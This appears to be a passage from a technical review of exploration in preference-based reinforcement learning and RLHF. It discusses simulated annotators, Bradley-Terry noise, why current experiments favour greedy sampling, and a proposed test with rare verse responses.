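Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that methods for choosing queries do not account for the narrow range of behaviors available to choose from. Their method widens that range and keeps the reward model accurate near the current policy. It needed less feedback than earlier methods on several control tasks.

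B-Pref also tested imperfect teachers. Learners that did well with correct labels often did poorly when the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, or when its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model instead of always favoring the better clip.

### Why these tests favor greedy sampling

All of the language-model experiments above use simulated annotators. When the simulator used by Dwaracherla and colleagues labeled the same pair of responses twice, the labels matched only 62% of the time on average, while two InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the simulated labels aren't unrealistically consistent. But a simulator that follows Bradley-Terry exactly makes only the kind of random error that the reward model is designed to handle. Real annotators may also get tired, miss factual mistakes or favor confident answers, and collecting more comparisons doesn't average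 out these errors. They can hurt both greedy and exploratory methods, so it is hard to predict how human labels would change the ranking of the methods.

The simulator's 62% also suggests that very lopsided pairs were uncommon. If every pair were equally hard, 62% would correspond to a reward gap of about 1.1. Even a pair two standard deviations more consistent than average would have a gap of only about 2.9 and still provide a fifth as much information as an evenly matched pair. The choice of partner matters most when gaps are much larger than this.

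The models and tasks also make exploration less necessary. The trained models have at most about 9 billion parameters, and all start from versions that can already follow instructions or summarize posts. Such a model can improve a lot on ordinary chat prompts by giving its better responses more often. In Xie and colleagues' test, iterative DPO raised the starting model's AlpacaEval score from 9.1 to 27.3 without an exploration bonus.

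Two methods can score nearly the same even if both missed a much better kind of response. Xie and colleagues' three rounds involved roughly 120,000 responses. If the starting model produced some excellent kind of response once in a million samples, and training didn't change that rate, the chance of seeing it even once would have been only 11%. With β = 0.1, a reward about 1.4 units higher than usual would be enough to offset the KL penalty for such a response.

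A more decisive test would create the case in which theory predicts failure. For example, researchers could train a model to explain the tides almost always in prose, and use a simulated annotator that strongly prefers verse. They could make verse appear once in 100, 10,000 or a million samples, and count how many comparisons each method needs before the model regularly writes in verse. If the theory is right, the number needed under greedy sampling should grow roughly in proportion to the rarity of verse. Exploratory methods would have to succeed with fewer comparisons. XPO's practical bonus might not achieve this, because it doesn't direct the model toward verse.
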